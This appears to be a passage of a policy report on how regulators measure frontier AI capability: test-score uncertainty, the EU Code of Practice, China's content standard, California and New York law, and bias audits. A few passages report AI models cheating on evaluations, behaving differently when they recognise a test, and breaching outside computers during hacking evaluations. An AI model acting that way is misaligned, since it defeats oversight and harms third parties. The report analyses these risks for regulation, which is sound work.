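Officials have been more open about related work. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that in October NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents take significant actions without being instructed to. On 3 December members of the administration met companies that had signed a separate voluntary accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum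 internal controls by 31 January 2027. Neither document gives the criteria for a "covered" model.

### The case for secrecy and speed

Some secrecy is sensible in a test of hacking ability, because a developer that knows the tasks in advance can train its model to fail them. Publishing detailed tasks might also show foreign governments which attacks American officials fear most. De Mooy criticizes the framework but accepts that reviewing such models before release is reasonable in principle and that some technical detail should stay classified.

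The order also gave the government a framework less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos, almost certainly sooner than legislation would have. The NSA can revise its benchmark without a public consultation. The framework is voluntary partly because a president cannot create new mandatory rules by executive order without powers that Congress has already granted.

But officials can keep the tasks secret and still publish the threshold. De Mooy points to export controls, under which the government published figures for encryption and computing hardware but kept its assessment methods classified. Companies can design products to fall just below published limits, as Nvidia did. For AI, De Mooy suggests publishing only the categories of capability that lead to designation and the standard of evidence, which would avoid some of this problem and let developers know what matters without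 seeing the test.

### Objections to the order

The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that, unlike with a compute threshold, a developer may not know whether its model will qualify under the order even when the model is finished. The public also did not get the usual chance to comment on the criteria.

A developer that disagrees with a designation has no obvious remedy. Under Section 5, the order creates no right that a company could enforce in court. De Mooy proposes requiring written reasons, allowing an appeal to a different authority and setting a fixed maximum period, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked another legal power.

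The choice of trusted partners is equally opaque. De Mooy reports that about 100 organisations had early access by August, and that there were no published criteria for joining them. According to Tom's Hardware, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its influence over access against companies it was in conflict with.

Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* also questions whether an intelligence agency like the NSA should do this work at all. The NSA has its own uses for a model that is good at breaking into computers, so it may not judge early access purely by what is safest for the public. Foreign developers also worry that their own governments may not want them to hand unreleased models to a US intelligence agency.

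The most serious criticism is that the framework is voluntary in name only. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, the publicly available version of Mythos. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but it led to the models' removal from public access for everyone, which lasted nineteen days by De Mooy's count.

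Two weeks later OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said openly that the government had asked it to. The administration approved a broad launch in early July, according to Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026). Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported.

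Conner's think tank is on the left, but the Foundation for American Innovation, on the right, also calls the order a de facto licensing regime in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The paper's author had predicted this when Trump signed the order.

These events do not show how the framework works, because officials had not finished it. The action against Anthropic also relied on export-control powers, which the clause ruling out licences does not affect, since it limits only what section 3 of the order authorises. Conner himself accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. But developers deciding whether to volunteer now know that the government can use other powers to take a model off the market, which gives them good reason to cooperate. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) likewise suggests that the risk of national security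 scrutiny could make participation close to mandatory in practice.

By contrast, some developers may choose not to participate because the framework is voluntary. Chinese companies, which make many of the best open models, have little reason to seek the American government's goodwill. One of their models could have the abilities that the benchmark is meant to detect and still reach American users without a review.

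### A proposal for outside assessors

The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody with the relevant expertise to catch the agency's mistakes.

It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Several have already worked on AI and cybersecurity with the agencies involved, and have the secure buildings and cleared staff needed for classified testing. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still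 make the final decision. NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what each organisation does.

The proposal would add time and cost, which the Federation considers manageable because the centres already have government contracts. It is clearly better than having no outside check, but the centres would be more independent of developers than of the NSA, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which sponsors the centres and would choose the assessors. Developers also wouldn't know in advance whether their models were likely to qualify unless the government published something about the threshold.

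### Why a score is an unstable trigger

Even an open and independent process would have to deal with the uncertainty in test results. Suppose that a rule covers any model able to pass at least half of a certain kind of hacking task. Testers try 40 tasks and the model passes 18, or 45 per cent. The 40 tasks are only a sample of all the tasks they might have chosen, and the usual formula for the sampling error gives:

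√(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.079

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives an interval of about 31 to 60 per cent, so the model's true pass rate could easily be above or below the 50 per cent line.

With 40 tasks, the whole confidence interval lies above 50 per cent only if the model passes at least 27, and below 50 per cent only if it passes 13 or fewer. Any result from 14 to 26 is inconclusive. Testers would need about 380 tasks to distinguish a 45 per cent score from a 50 per cent threshold with the same confidence, and realistic hacking tasks are expensive to build. Repeating the same 40 tasks would show how consistently the model performs on them, but little about how it would perform on others.

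Allowing repeated attempts can also change a model's score. A model that solves a task one time in ten has a 65 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Whether that should count as a pass depends on how many attempts an attacker would get. They may get many if failures go unnoticed, but only one if a failure sets off an alarm.

The harness can matter even more than the sample. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure danger, but a rule with an 80 per cent threshold would have covered the model only with the second harness. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models, but the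 better-equipped one is more informative about what an attacker could do, provided that attackers could get something similar.

Scoring rules can produce still larger differences. METR, a research organisation, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In METR's June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours when attempts in which the model cheated were counted as failures to more than 270 hours when they were counted as successes. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the upper figure shows little more than that the time horizon is very long.

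Cheating is especially hard to score in a test of hacking. A model that passes by exploiting a flaw in the test software has not done the assigned task, but it has shown the kind of ability the testers are looking for.

Scoring only the final result can also hide problems. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gave the AP the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a huge mistake along the way. Testers would find the mistake only by checking every step.

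### What the drafter has to fix

A statute or regulation that relies on a score has to settle these matters or name somebody who will. Otherwise the people running the test effectively decide which models the rule covers.

| Matter to fix | What can go wrong | A workable provision |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | The tasks miss the dangerous ability, or developers train against them | Publish the categories; keep the tasks secret and replace them as they wear out |
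| Harness | The same model passes with one set of tools and fails with another | Use the best tools that a likely attacker could obtain |
| Elicitation effort | Safeguards or poor prompts hide an ability | Test without safeguards, with a minimum amount of expert effort |
| Number of runs | Luck decides the result | Fix the number of tasks and the attempts at each |
| Scoring rule | Testers decide what counts as success after seeing the results | Define cheating and partial success beforehand; keep a record of every step |
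| Decision rule under uncertainty | Officials and developers read the same inconclusive score differently | State how confident the agency must be |
| Cost of errors | Nobody has weighed needless reviews against missed dangers | State which error matters more, and who pays for further tests |

The last two matters are policy choices that no amount of testing expertise can settle. Three plausible decision rules treat the same scores quite differently:

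| Decision rule | Passes needed out of 40 | Model with 18 passes | Model with 24 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the model if it scores at least 50% | 20 | Outside the rule | Covered |
| Cover it unless the whole 95% interval is below 50% | 14 | Covered | Covered |
| Cover it only if the whole 95% interval is above 50% | 27 | Outside the rule | Outside the rule |

The rule that needs only 14 passes makes the developer bear the uncertainty, much as the EU's presumption of systemic risk does. The rule that needs 27 gives the developer the benefit of the doubt, as British prosecutors do for drivers who are barely over the breath-alcohol limit.

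A drafter can choose between decision rules by comparing the harm from the two possible errors. Covering a harmless model takes up its developer's time and money, while missing a dangerous one harms the people whose computers are attacked. If missing a dangerous model would do 20 times as much harm as reviewing a harmless one, the agency should cover any model with more than a 1 in 21 chance (about 5 per cent) of being dangerous. The 20 is only an illustration, but every decision rule implies some such ratio, even if nobody has written it down.

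The agency can reasonably cover doubtful cases when designation leads only to a review of up to 30 days. It should need stronger evidence if designation can lead to the model's withdrawal from the market, as the export controls did in June, because a false alarm would then do far more harm.

Using more tasks would reduce both kinds of error, but it would also cost more. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told CNN that CAISI lacks the staff and computing power that large technology companies have for rigorous testing. Even a much better-funded agency could not test every model this thoroughly, so it would still need an inexpensive first filter, such as training compute, to decide which ones to test.

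## Requiring developers to test their models

A government can require developers to test their models instead of testing them itself. The EU, China, California and New York have all written rules that rely on developers' own tests. The rules differ mainly in who chooses the tests and who decides what counts as a pass. China's standard sets the number of test questions and the pass rate. The EU sets demanding requirements for how developers test, but each developer chooses its own pass mark and has to justify it to a regulator. California and New York require large developers to publish a testing policy and summaries of the results.

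### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, mostly those above the 10²⁵ threshold. They must evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, or red-teaming. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. The article doesn't specify any particular test, and few standardised protocols existed when legislators passed it in 2024.

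The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) spells out the Act's duties in ten commitments on safety and security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety and security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their most advanced models. The Commission accepts the Code as a way to show compliance with the Act, although following it is not conclusive proof.

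### One model's path through the Code

A company training a model that will exceed the threshold must adopt a safety and security framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release. The framework sets out how the company will judge risks and what protections it will add as the model becomes more capable. It also lists trigger points, such as a certain amount of training compute, at which the company will run quick, often automated tests. A worrying result can lead to a fuller assessment before training finishes.

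**Identifying risks.** A full assessment is always due before release. The company has to consider four risks whatever the model:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- humans losing the ability to direct or shut down the model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

It must also look for other systemic risks, for example to critical infrastructure, and write scenarios describing how each one might come about.

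**Running evaluations.** To test for cyberattack risk, the company might use question sets, simulated networks or an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Some of the testing must be open-ended, because a fixed test can only find abilities its designers thought of. The results must be accurate and reproducible, and they must indicate how the model would behave outside the test. Samwald and colleagues suggest, among other things, using large enough samples, keeping test questions out of the training data and reading what the model did instead of relying on its score.

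Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as a likely attacker could. If criminals could give the model hacking software and let it run for days, testers should do the same. They must also test the model the way customers will use it, so if the company plans to sell it with a web browser, they must test it with one.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' practices with this requirement. Its examples include flexible limits on how much text a model can process in hacking tests and, in some weapons-related tests, counting a task as passed if any of five attempts succeeds.

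**Comparing the results with risk tiers.** The company defines the tiers itself. They must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. Suppose the company has set these three for hacking:

1. The model helps a beginner carry out known attacks.
2. It can break into a poorly defended company network by itself.
3. It can do the same to a well-defended network.

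In tests, the model easily reaches the first tier and completes some of the second-tier tasks. The Code requires a safety margin to cover improvements after release and abilities that testers may have missed. So the company should probably treat the model as having reached the second tier, add the protections its framework lists for that tier, and assess the risk again. It may release the model only if it concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable.

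Independent evaluators must also test the model, with adequate access, information, time and computing power. They cannot be financially dependent on the company or under its control. The company can skip outside testing if the new model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must treat the lack of outside testing as an additional source of uncertainty.

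The company sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report justifies the decision to release the model and describes the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It includes all the relevant test results, how testers elicited the model's abilities, and at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection prevents the company from showing only examples that make its model look safe.

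The report is due by the day of release. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report and then the full one up to 15 business days later. The Office does not have to approve the report before the model goes on sale, so it may first see the evidence when customers are already using the model. The company publishes a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

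### Who signed, and what the others must show

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The safety chapter is relevant only to the few signatories whose models carry systemic risk. TechInformed reported that xAI signed only that chapter and criticised the rest of the Code for "overreach". Meta refused to sign any of the Code, calling it too restrictive, and no Chinese company is on the list.

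Article 55 still applies to companies that do not sign the Code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must show that they comply by other adequate means, such as a gap analysis that compares what the company does with what the Code requires. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. The Code therefore influences even companies that reject it, since they may have to explain each way they depart from it.

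### China's question banks and pass rates

China's standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, covers generative AI services offered to the public, especially those that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. It supports the system under which such services register with regulators. "GB/T" means the standard is recommended, but a company that needs to register has a strong reason to follow it.

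The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including inciting subversion, promoting terrorism and spreading harmful false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations, and seven involve other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two cover inaccurate and unhelpful answers in specialised services such as medical information.

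The developer builds three banks of questions and draws a random sample from each.

| What the test checks | Minimum bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether it answers questions it should answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

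Human reviewers check one sample of 1,000 answers. Software checks another, using keywords or a model trained to recognise prohibited content. At least 90 per cent of the answers must pass each check. The 90 per cent rate is among the standard's main requirements, while the sample sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix of reference methods.

The last test in the table stops a developer from passing by making its model refuse all sensitive questions. The test's questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, as well as gender and health.

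With the minimum sample sizes, a model must give at least 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000 to pass. It must also refuse at least 285 of the 300 questions it should refuse, and no more than 15 of the 300 it should answer. With these thresholds, there is little doubt about whether a given set of results passes.

But they allow serious failures on particular risks. The main bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks involving core values and discrimination, and 20 on each of the other 14:

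(17 × 50) + (14 × 20) = 1,130

The developer can decide how to distribute the remaining 870 questions. If it puts them all into the first 17 categories, nine of the other categories, perhaps including privacy, defamation and trade secrets, will have 180 questions between them, or 9 per cent of the bank. A model that answered all 180 unacceptably and the rest well would score 91 per cent on average and would usually pass. The refusal test might not catch the problem either, because it has to cover only the 17 categories.

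A minimum pass rate for each risk would fix this, though 20 questions are too few to measure a pass rate precisely.

The 31 risks do not specifically include weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Some dangerous answers would count under broader headings, such as endangering national security or somebody's health. But the test is based on the text of the answers, so it would not show whether a model could break into a network if given the tools.

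The standard's predecessor did mention these dangers. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the committee responsible for China's cybersecurity standards, told providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans or copy itself. It also warned that people might use AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It specified no tests for these dangers, and the requirements in the 2025 standard do not repeat the warning.

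### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer decides whether a model has abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what protections it applies, and how it uses outside assessors. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside assessors were involved.

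The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with mass-casualty weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

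The law does not specify a test for any of these dangers, a pass mark or a minimum amount of testing. A developer must describe its approach to outside assessment but does not have to hire an outside assessor. A developer can therefore use a weak test and still comply with the law if it has not committed to a better one in its framework and it describes the results honestly.

SB 53 covers models that the public has never used. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This is useful because a company may use a powerful model for its own research long before selling it.

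New York's RAISE Act, as amended, mostly follows California's approach and will require large developers to publish similar information. The version the legislature first passed would have gone further by requiring developers to keep enough detail about their tests for an outsider to repeat them, and by barring them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

A developer can use one framework for several jurisdictions. METR (2025) wrote an example based on the EU Code and SB 53. It defines risk tiers by capability, describes the protections for each, and estimates when the company's models might reach higher tiers. It also commits the company to state-of-the-art elicitation, which SB 53 does not require. A company that already follows the EU Code would therefore need little extra testing to comply with SB 53.

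### How the three approaches compare

| | EU | China | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Detailed on methods, with no common pass mark | Exact sample sizes and pass rates | A list of subjects that the framework must cover |
| Room for gaming | The developer sets its tiers and chooses the evaluators | The developer can choose easy questions or train on similar ones | The developer can promise very little |
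| Cost | High, with weeks of expert work on each model | Fairly low, and mostly spent on checking answers | Low for a developer that already tests its models |
| Adaptability | Good, because methods must keep up with the state of the art | Mixed, because questions change monthly but pass rates are fixed | Good, because developers can revise their frameworks |
| Severe risks | Four that every developer must assess | Covered only indirectly | Covered, but as thoroughly as the developer chooses |

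China could set exact figures partly because its test is easy to score. A trained reviewer can usually tell whether an answer contains a slur or reveals somebody's address. Judging whether a model would help someone make a pathogen is much harder, because that depends on the person's skills, the laboratory work and many steps that a written test leaves out. A 90 per cent pass mark on a biology test would therefore be a poor measure of danger, even though it would make the rule look precise.

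The EU's flexibility makes the Code harder to apply. In October 2026 the EU's Publications Office issued the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret just one of the Code's ten commitments, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. The testing requirements also use words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" throughout, and a company and a regulator can easily disagree about what they mean.

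Developers can game all three approaches. The Chinese standard, for example, encourages developers to improve their models by training them on risky questions, and a developer can then use very similar questions in the assessment. Regulators or outside laboratories could prevent this by applying the same method with their own questions.

In the EU, a company can avoid external evaluation by showing that its model is no riskier than an earlier one. Part of the evidence is that the new model scores no higher on a set of lightweight benchmarks, so a company would have an incentive to choose benchmarks on which its model had not improved. The Code limits this by also requiring the company to consider other known differences between the models and to allow for measurement error. The AI Office can check the company's reasoning but would have to notice the problem in a long report.

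SB 53 requires developers to follow the framework they publish, which gives them an incentive to keep it vague. A company that commits to demanding tests has more ways to break the law than one that writes in generalities. Public criticism may discourage this, but only if readers can recognise a vague framework and care enough to object.

The Chinese standard and the EU Code also require very different amounts of work. Under the Chinese standard, people would check 1,600 answers (1,000 for content and 600 for refusals), which takes about 53 hours at two minutes per answer. The standard also calls for checks on the training data, including a manual review of at least 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images. A small team could still probably do most of this work in a few weeks. The EU Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most individual evaluations, and the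 company needs specialists in several fields.

The Chinese approach is practical for content that regulators want to keep out of a chatbot. The EU's approach is clearly the best of the three for severe risks, because it requires developers to look for specific dangers using methods that might find them. The state laws are better than no duty at all, and they let outsiders compare what companies promise, but a careless company can comply while learning very little about its model.

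### Who should choose the tests

Developers have good reasons to want to choose their own tests. They know how they trained the model, where it is improving fastest and which tools make it work best. Even government testers depend on this knowledge. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), recommends regular technical discussions with the company's staff before and during testing.

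Tests also go out of date quickly. If a law names a test, companies have to keep running it even after every leading model can pass it, and they may spend less time developing better tests. Samwald and colleagues accept part of this argument, describing the search for effective methods as an "evolving challenge". They say that alternative methods deserve recognition if they achieve equal or better safety more efficiently.

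The main argument against leaving testing to developers concerns their incentives. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model wants to release it, and each choice about testing affects whether it can. The company could use an easier task, stop testing early, or set the next risk tier just above the model's score. These choices can produce a misleading result even if nobody lies, because staff under pressure may sincerely prefer the interpretation that allows a release.

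Companies are also hard to compare when they use different tests. If one developer reports that its model failed a difficult hacking test and another reports that its model failed an easy one, a reader could wrongly conclude that the two models are equally safe.

Companies also lack some of the knowledge needed to test their models. UK AISI argues that government evaluators can draw on national security expertise when judging how much a model would help an attacker. A developer may not know which step in making a weapon is hardest, and officials may be unwilling to tell them.

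These arguments support dividing the work between developers and a public body. Developers are best placed to design additional tests and search for unexpected abilities. For the most severe risks, the public body should set the minimum conditions and keep some of its own tests hidden from developers. This would cost more than relying on developers and would need a better-resourced agency than the American testing centre. But when a mistake could cause many deaths, the company that profits from a release should not alone decide whether the tests were good enough.

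### The conditions of a test

Even if a law lets developers choose the tests, it needs to set the testing conditions. Otherwise a company can truthfully report that it tested its model and leave out the conditions that made the result reassuring.

Developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, so test results from an early version may not apply to the product. They may also sell several versions with different tools or safeguards. The EU Code treats three kinds of version as parts of the same model: the most advanced, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the company's earlier justification, it must complete a new assessment before releasing the change. Another country's law could require developers to identify the exact version tested and list every later change.

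Testers need to test models both with and without safeguards. Testing without them, as the American centre often does, matters because someone may steal the model or get around its protections. Attacking the safeguards shows how well they work.

The AI Security Institute's testers asked for a "helpful only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests, along with the version for release. They also wanted to turn other safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model. The EU Code requires that evaluation teams have adequate access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate.

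The Chinese content test falls between the two. It assesses the model's output before any filter removes prohibited material, but leaves in place the refusals the model learned in training.

**Time and computing power.** A minimum testing period is of limited use without enough computing power. A hacking task might take a model two days, so ten attempts in a row would take 20 days, plus time to study the results and fix faults in the test. Running the attempts in parallel saves much of that time but needs more computing power. The EU Code covers both time and computing power, although it gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period, not a strict minimum.

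Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, so a duty to test should require developers to look for signs of this and report them.

**Containment.** During several tests of hacking ability in 2026, AI models reached computers outside the test. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Anthropic also disclosed that some of its models had breached outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

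These accidents show that a testing duty has two conflicting aims, to find out what a model can do and to keep the test safe. A hacking test is most informative when testers use a model without safeguards, give it good tools and encourage it to keep trying, but this combination is also the most dangerous if the model gets out of the test environment. A law that requires better elicitation without requiring better containment could make such accidents more likely.

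The EU Code only partly addresses the risk that a model under test will attack somebody else's computers. It requires developers to isolate models, for example in virtual machines, but lists this as protection against a model copying its own parameters elsewhere. It also calls for appropriate security when evaluators get more access than usual. Neither provision specifically requires developers to prevent such attacks.

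The isolation requirement is part of the Code's security commitment, which does not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download. The exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief could download the better model instead, but much less sense for containment, because a model can damage an outside company's network even if a stronger model is freely available.

A containment duty could require developers to use simulated targets, block outside connections by default and list any exceptions. Someone who did not build the test should check the isolation before it begins, since a misconfiguration caused the Anthropic breaches. Staff or software should also monitor the agents during the test and be able to stop them immediately. Some tests need internet access, such as those that check whether a model can find information that would help an attacker. For these, the developer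 could give the model a stored copy of the relevant websites, which would make the test slightly less realistic but much safer for others.

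## Why a measurement does not by itself settle a legal duty

A developer may know its model's training compute to within a few per cent and have many test scores, and still not know whether it has obeyed the law. To judge from measurements, which have some error, whether a company has met or breached a legal duty, somebody has to make several decisions that have little to do with measuring.

### Four gaps

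People who design tests say a proxy has construct validity when it captures the thing it stands for. Suppose a law against biased software forbids developers from using an applicant's race as an input. An inspector can check compliance with near certainty. But Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, point out that a model can still learn to discriminate from data that correlates with race, such as postcodes. Such software would pass the inspection while treating applicants no better than before.

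Measurements are also uncertain, but a court has to decide yes or no whether someone broke the law. If software that detects AI-generated pictures wrongly flags one genuine photograph in a hundred, a news agency that publishes 10,000 genuine photographs would see about 100 of them flagged as unlabelled fakes. A flag is a good reason to look at a picture again, but it can't establish that the agency broke a labelling law.

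Some legal duties also use open-ended terms. Since 2 December 2026 the EU AI Act has banned systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent it. An engineer building a filter to meet this standard needs to know how many attempts in a million are allowed to succeed, and how persistent a user the filter must withstand. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) lists the kinds of safeguard that the Act's introductory text mentions, such as cleaning the training data and filtering outputs, but the list includes no success rate.

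Finally, one side has to lose when the evidence is missing or inconclusive. A regulator might find an AI-generated video with no mark in it, and the company whose system made the video might reply that somebody must have removed the mark. The regulator will probably fail if it has to disprove this. If the company has to prove it instead, it will lose without records, even if it is telling the truth.

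A better instrument reduces measurement error and leaves the other three problems much as they were.

### Prescribing a design, a result or a process

Legislators can choose which part of a company's work a rule controls. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes three types of rule. A technology-based rule prescribes a design or a step, such as fitting a particular filter to a chimney. A performance-based rule prescribes a result, such as a limit on how much of a chemical workers may breathe in, and leaves the method to the company. A management-based rule requires the company to find its own hazards, choose its own controls and check that they work.

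American meat inspection moved towards the management-based form in the 1990s. Inspectors had long relied on looking at and smelling carcasses, a poor way to find bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture issued rules requiring each meat or poultry plant to analyse every stage of its processing, identify the points where it can control a hazard, set its own limit for each point and record whether it stays within that limit. Inspectors can read the plant's plan and records and take their own samples.

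Coglianese and Lazer advise that a government that can measure the result at a reasonable cost should usually prescribe the result. If it can't, but the companies are similar enough, and their technology stable enough, for one design to suit them all, it can prescribe that design. If neither condition holds, the case for a management-based rule is strongest.

Coglianese and Crum think most AI belongs in that last group, because developers build models in many ways, keep changing them and sell them for uses that nobody could list in advance. They make an exception for narrow tasks such as braking, where a regulator can reasonably expect AI-assisted brakes to pass the same test as any other brakes.

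| Form of rule | AI example | Gap it narrows | Gap it widens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Every AI-generated image must carry a label of a set size | Open words and measurement error, since an inspector only has to look for the label | Construct validity, since the label may stop preventing the harm as technology changes |
| Result | At least 90 per cent of a chatbot's sampled answers must be acceptable | Construct validity, if the test comes close to the harm | Measurement error, since a small difference in score can decide the case |
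| Management process | The company must identify and reduce foreseeable risks | Construct validity, since the law need not choose one measure for every risk | Open words and burden of proof, since somebody has to show that a plan was inadequate |

Coglianese and Crum (2025) warn in *Regulating Multifunctionality* that a company may find ways to score well on a required test while doing less about the real problem.

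There is some evidence that management-based rules work. *Leashes, not guardrails* cites research that found lower toxic air pollution in American states that required companies to plan for preventing it, and fewer foodborne illnesses after the hazard-planning rules took effect. But companies may not act on their plans. Massachusetts made companies that used large quantities of toxic chemicals write plans for using less, but did not require them to carry out the plans. California's SB 53 is stricter in this respect because developers have to follow the frameworks they publish.

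Most laws mix the forms. Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain uses outright, while Article 9 makes providers of high-risk systems manage risks throughout the system's life. Coglianese and Crum classify Article 10, on training data, as a fixed rule because it sets a standard for the data's "statistical properties". That seems to overstate the article's precision, because it requires "appropriate" properties, and a company still can't tell from the text how many older applicants its data should include.

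### New York's bias audits

New York City chose an exact measure for a narrow field, software that screens or scores people for jobs and promotions. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) took effect in July 2023. It requires employers that use such software to have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, to publish a summary of the results and to tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor has to report an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group that the tool selects most often. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give a simple example. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the women's ratio is:

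(40 ÷ 100) ÷ (50 ÷ 100) = 0.8

For a tool that gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

American federal agencies generally treat a selection ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice harms a group, though the agency that enforces employment discrimination law calls this four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Under that law, an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although federal law would still apply. In effect, the city made measurement the duty and hoped that publicity would influence employers.

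The formula is also imprecise for small samples. With 200 applicants, a 95 per cent confidence interval around the ratio of 0.8 runs from about 0.59 to 1.09, so the same result could come from a tool that badly disadvantages women or from one that slightly favours them.

Missing data can matter even more, because many applicants don't state their race or sex. Suppose the tool had advanced 45 women, for a comfortable ratio of 0.9, but another 50 applicants, 20 of them successful, had left the question blank. If those 50 were half men and half women, and all 20 successful ones were men, the true figures would be 70 men out of 125 and 45 women out of 125:

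(45 ÷ 125) ÷ (70 ÷ 125) ≈ 0.64

That is an extreme case, but Gerchick and colleagues studied 116 audits and found that missing data could often make a tool fail the four-fifths rule.

The median test for scoring tools has a construct validity problem because it doesn't measure who gets the highest scores. If an employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, a tool could put equal shares of men and women above the median, for a perfect ratio of 1, and still fill the top tenth almost entirely with men.

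The city's rules don't settle how the audit should be done, either. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), the rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor may leave out some historical data, as long as the summary discloses this.

### How employers' discretion emptied the duty

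These faults in the metric would have mattered more if many employers had used it. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for evidence of compliance about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report had found that more than 98 per cent of those companies used software to track applicants, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

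The main cause was the definition of a covered tool. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer does one of the following:

- relies on its output alone;
- gives its output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses its output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

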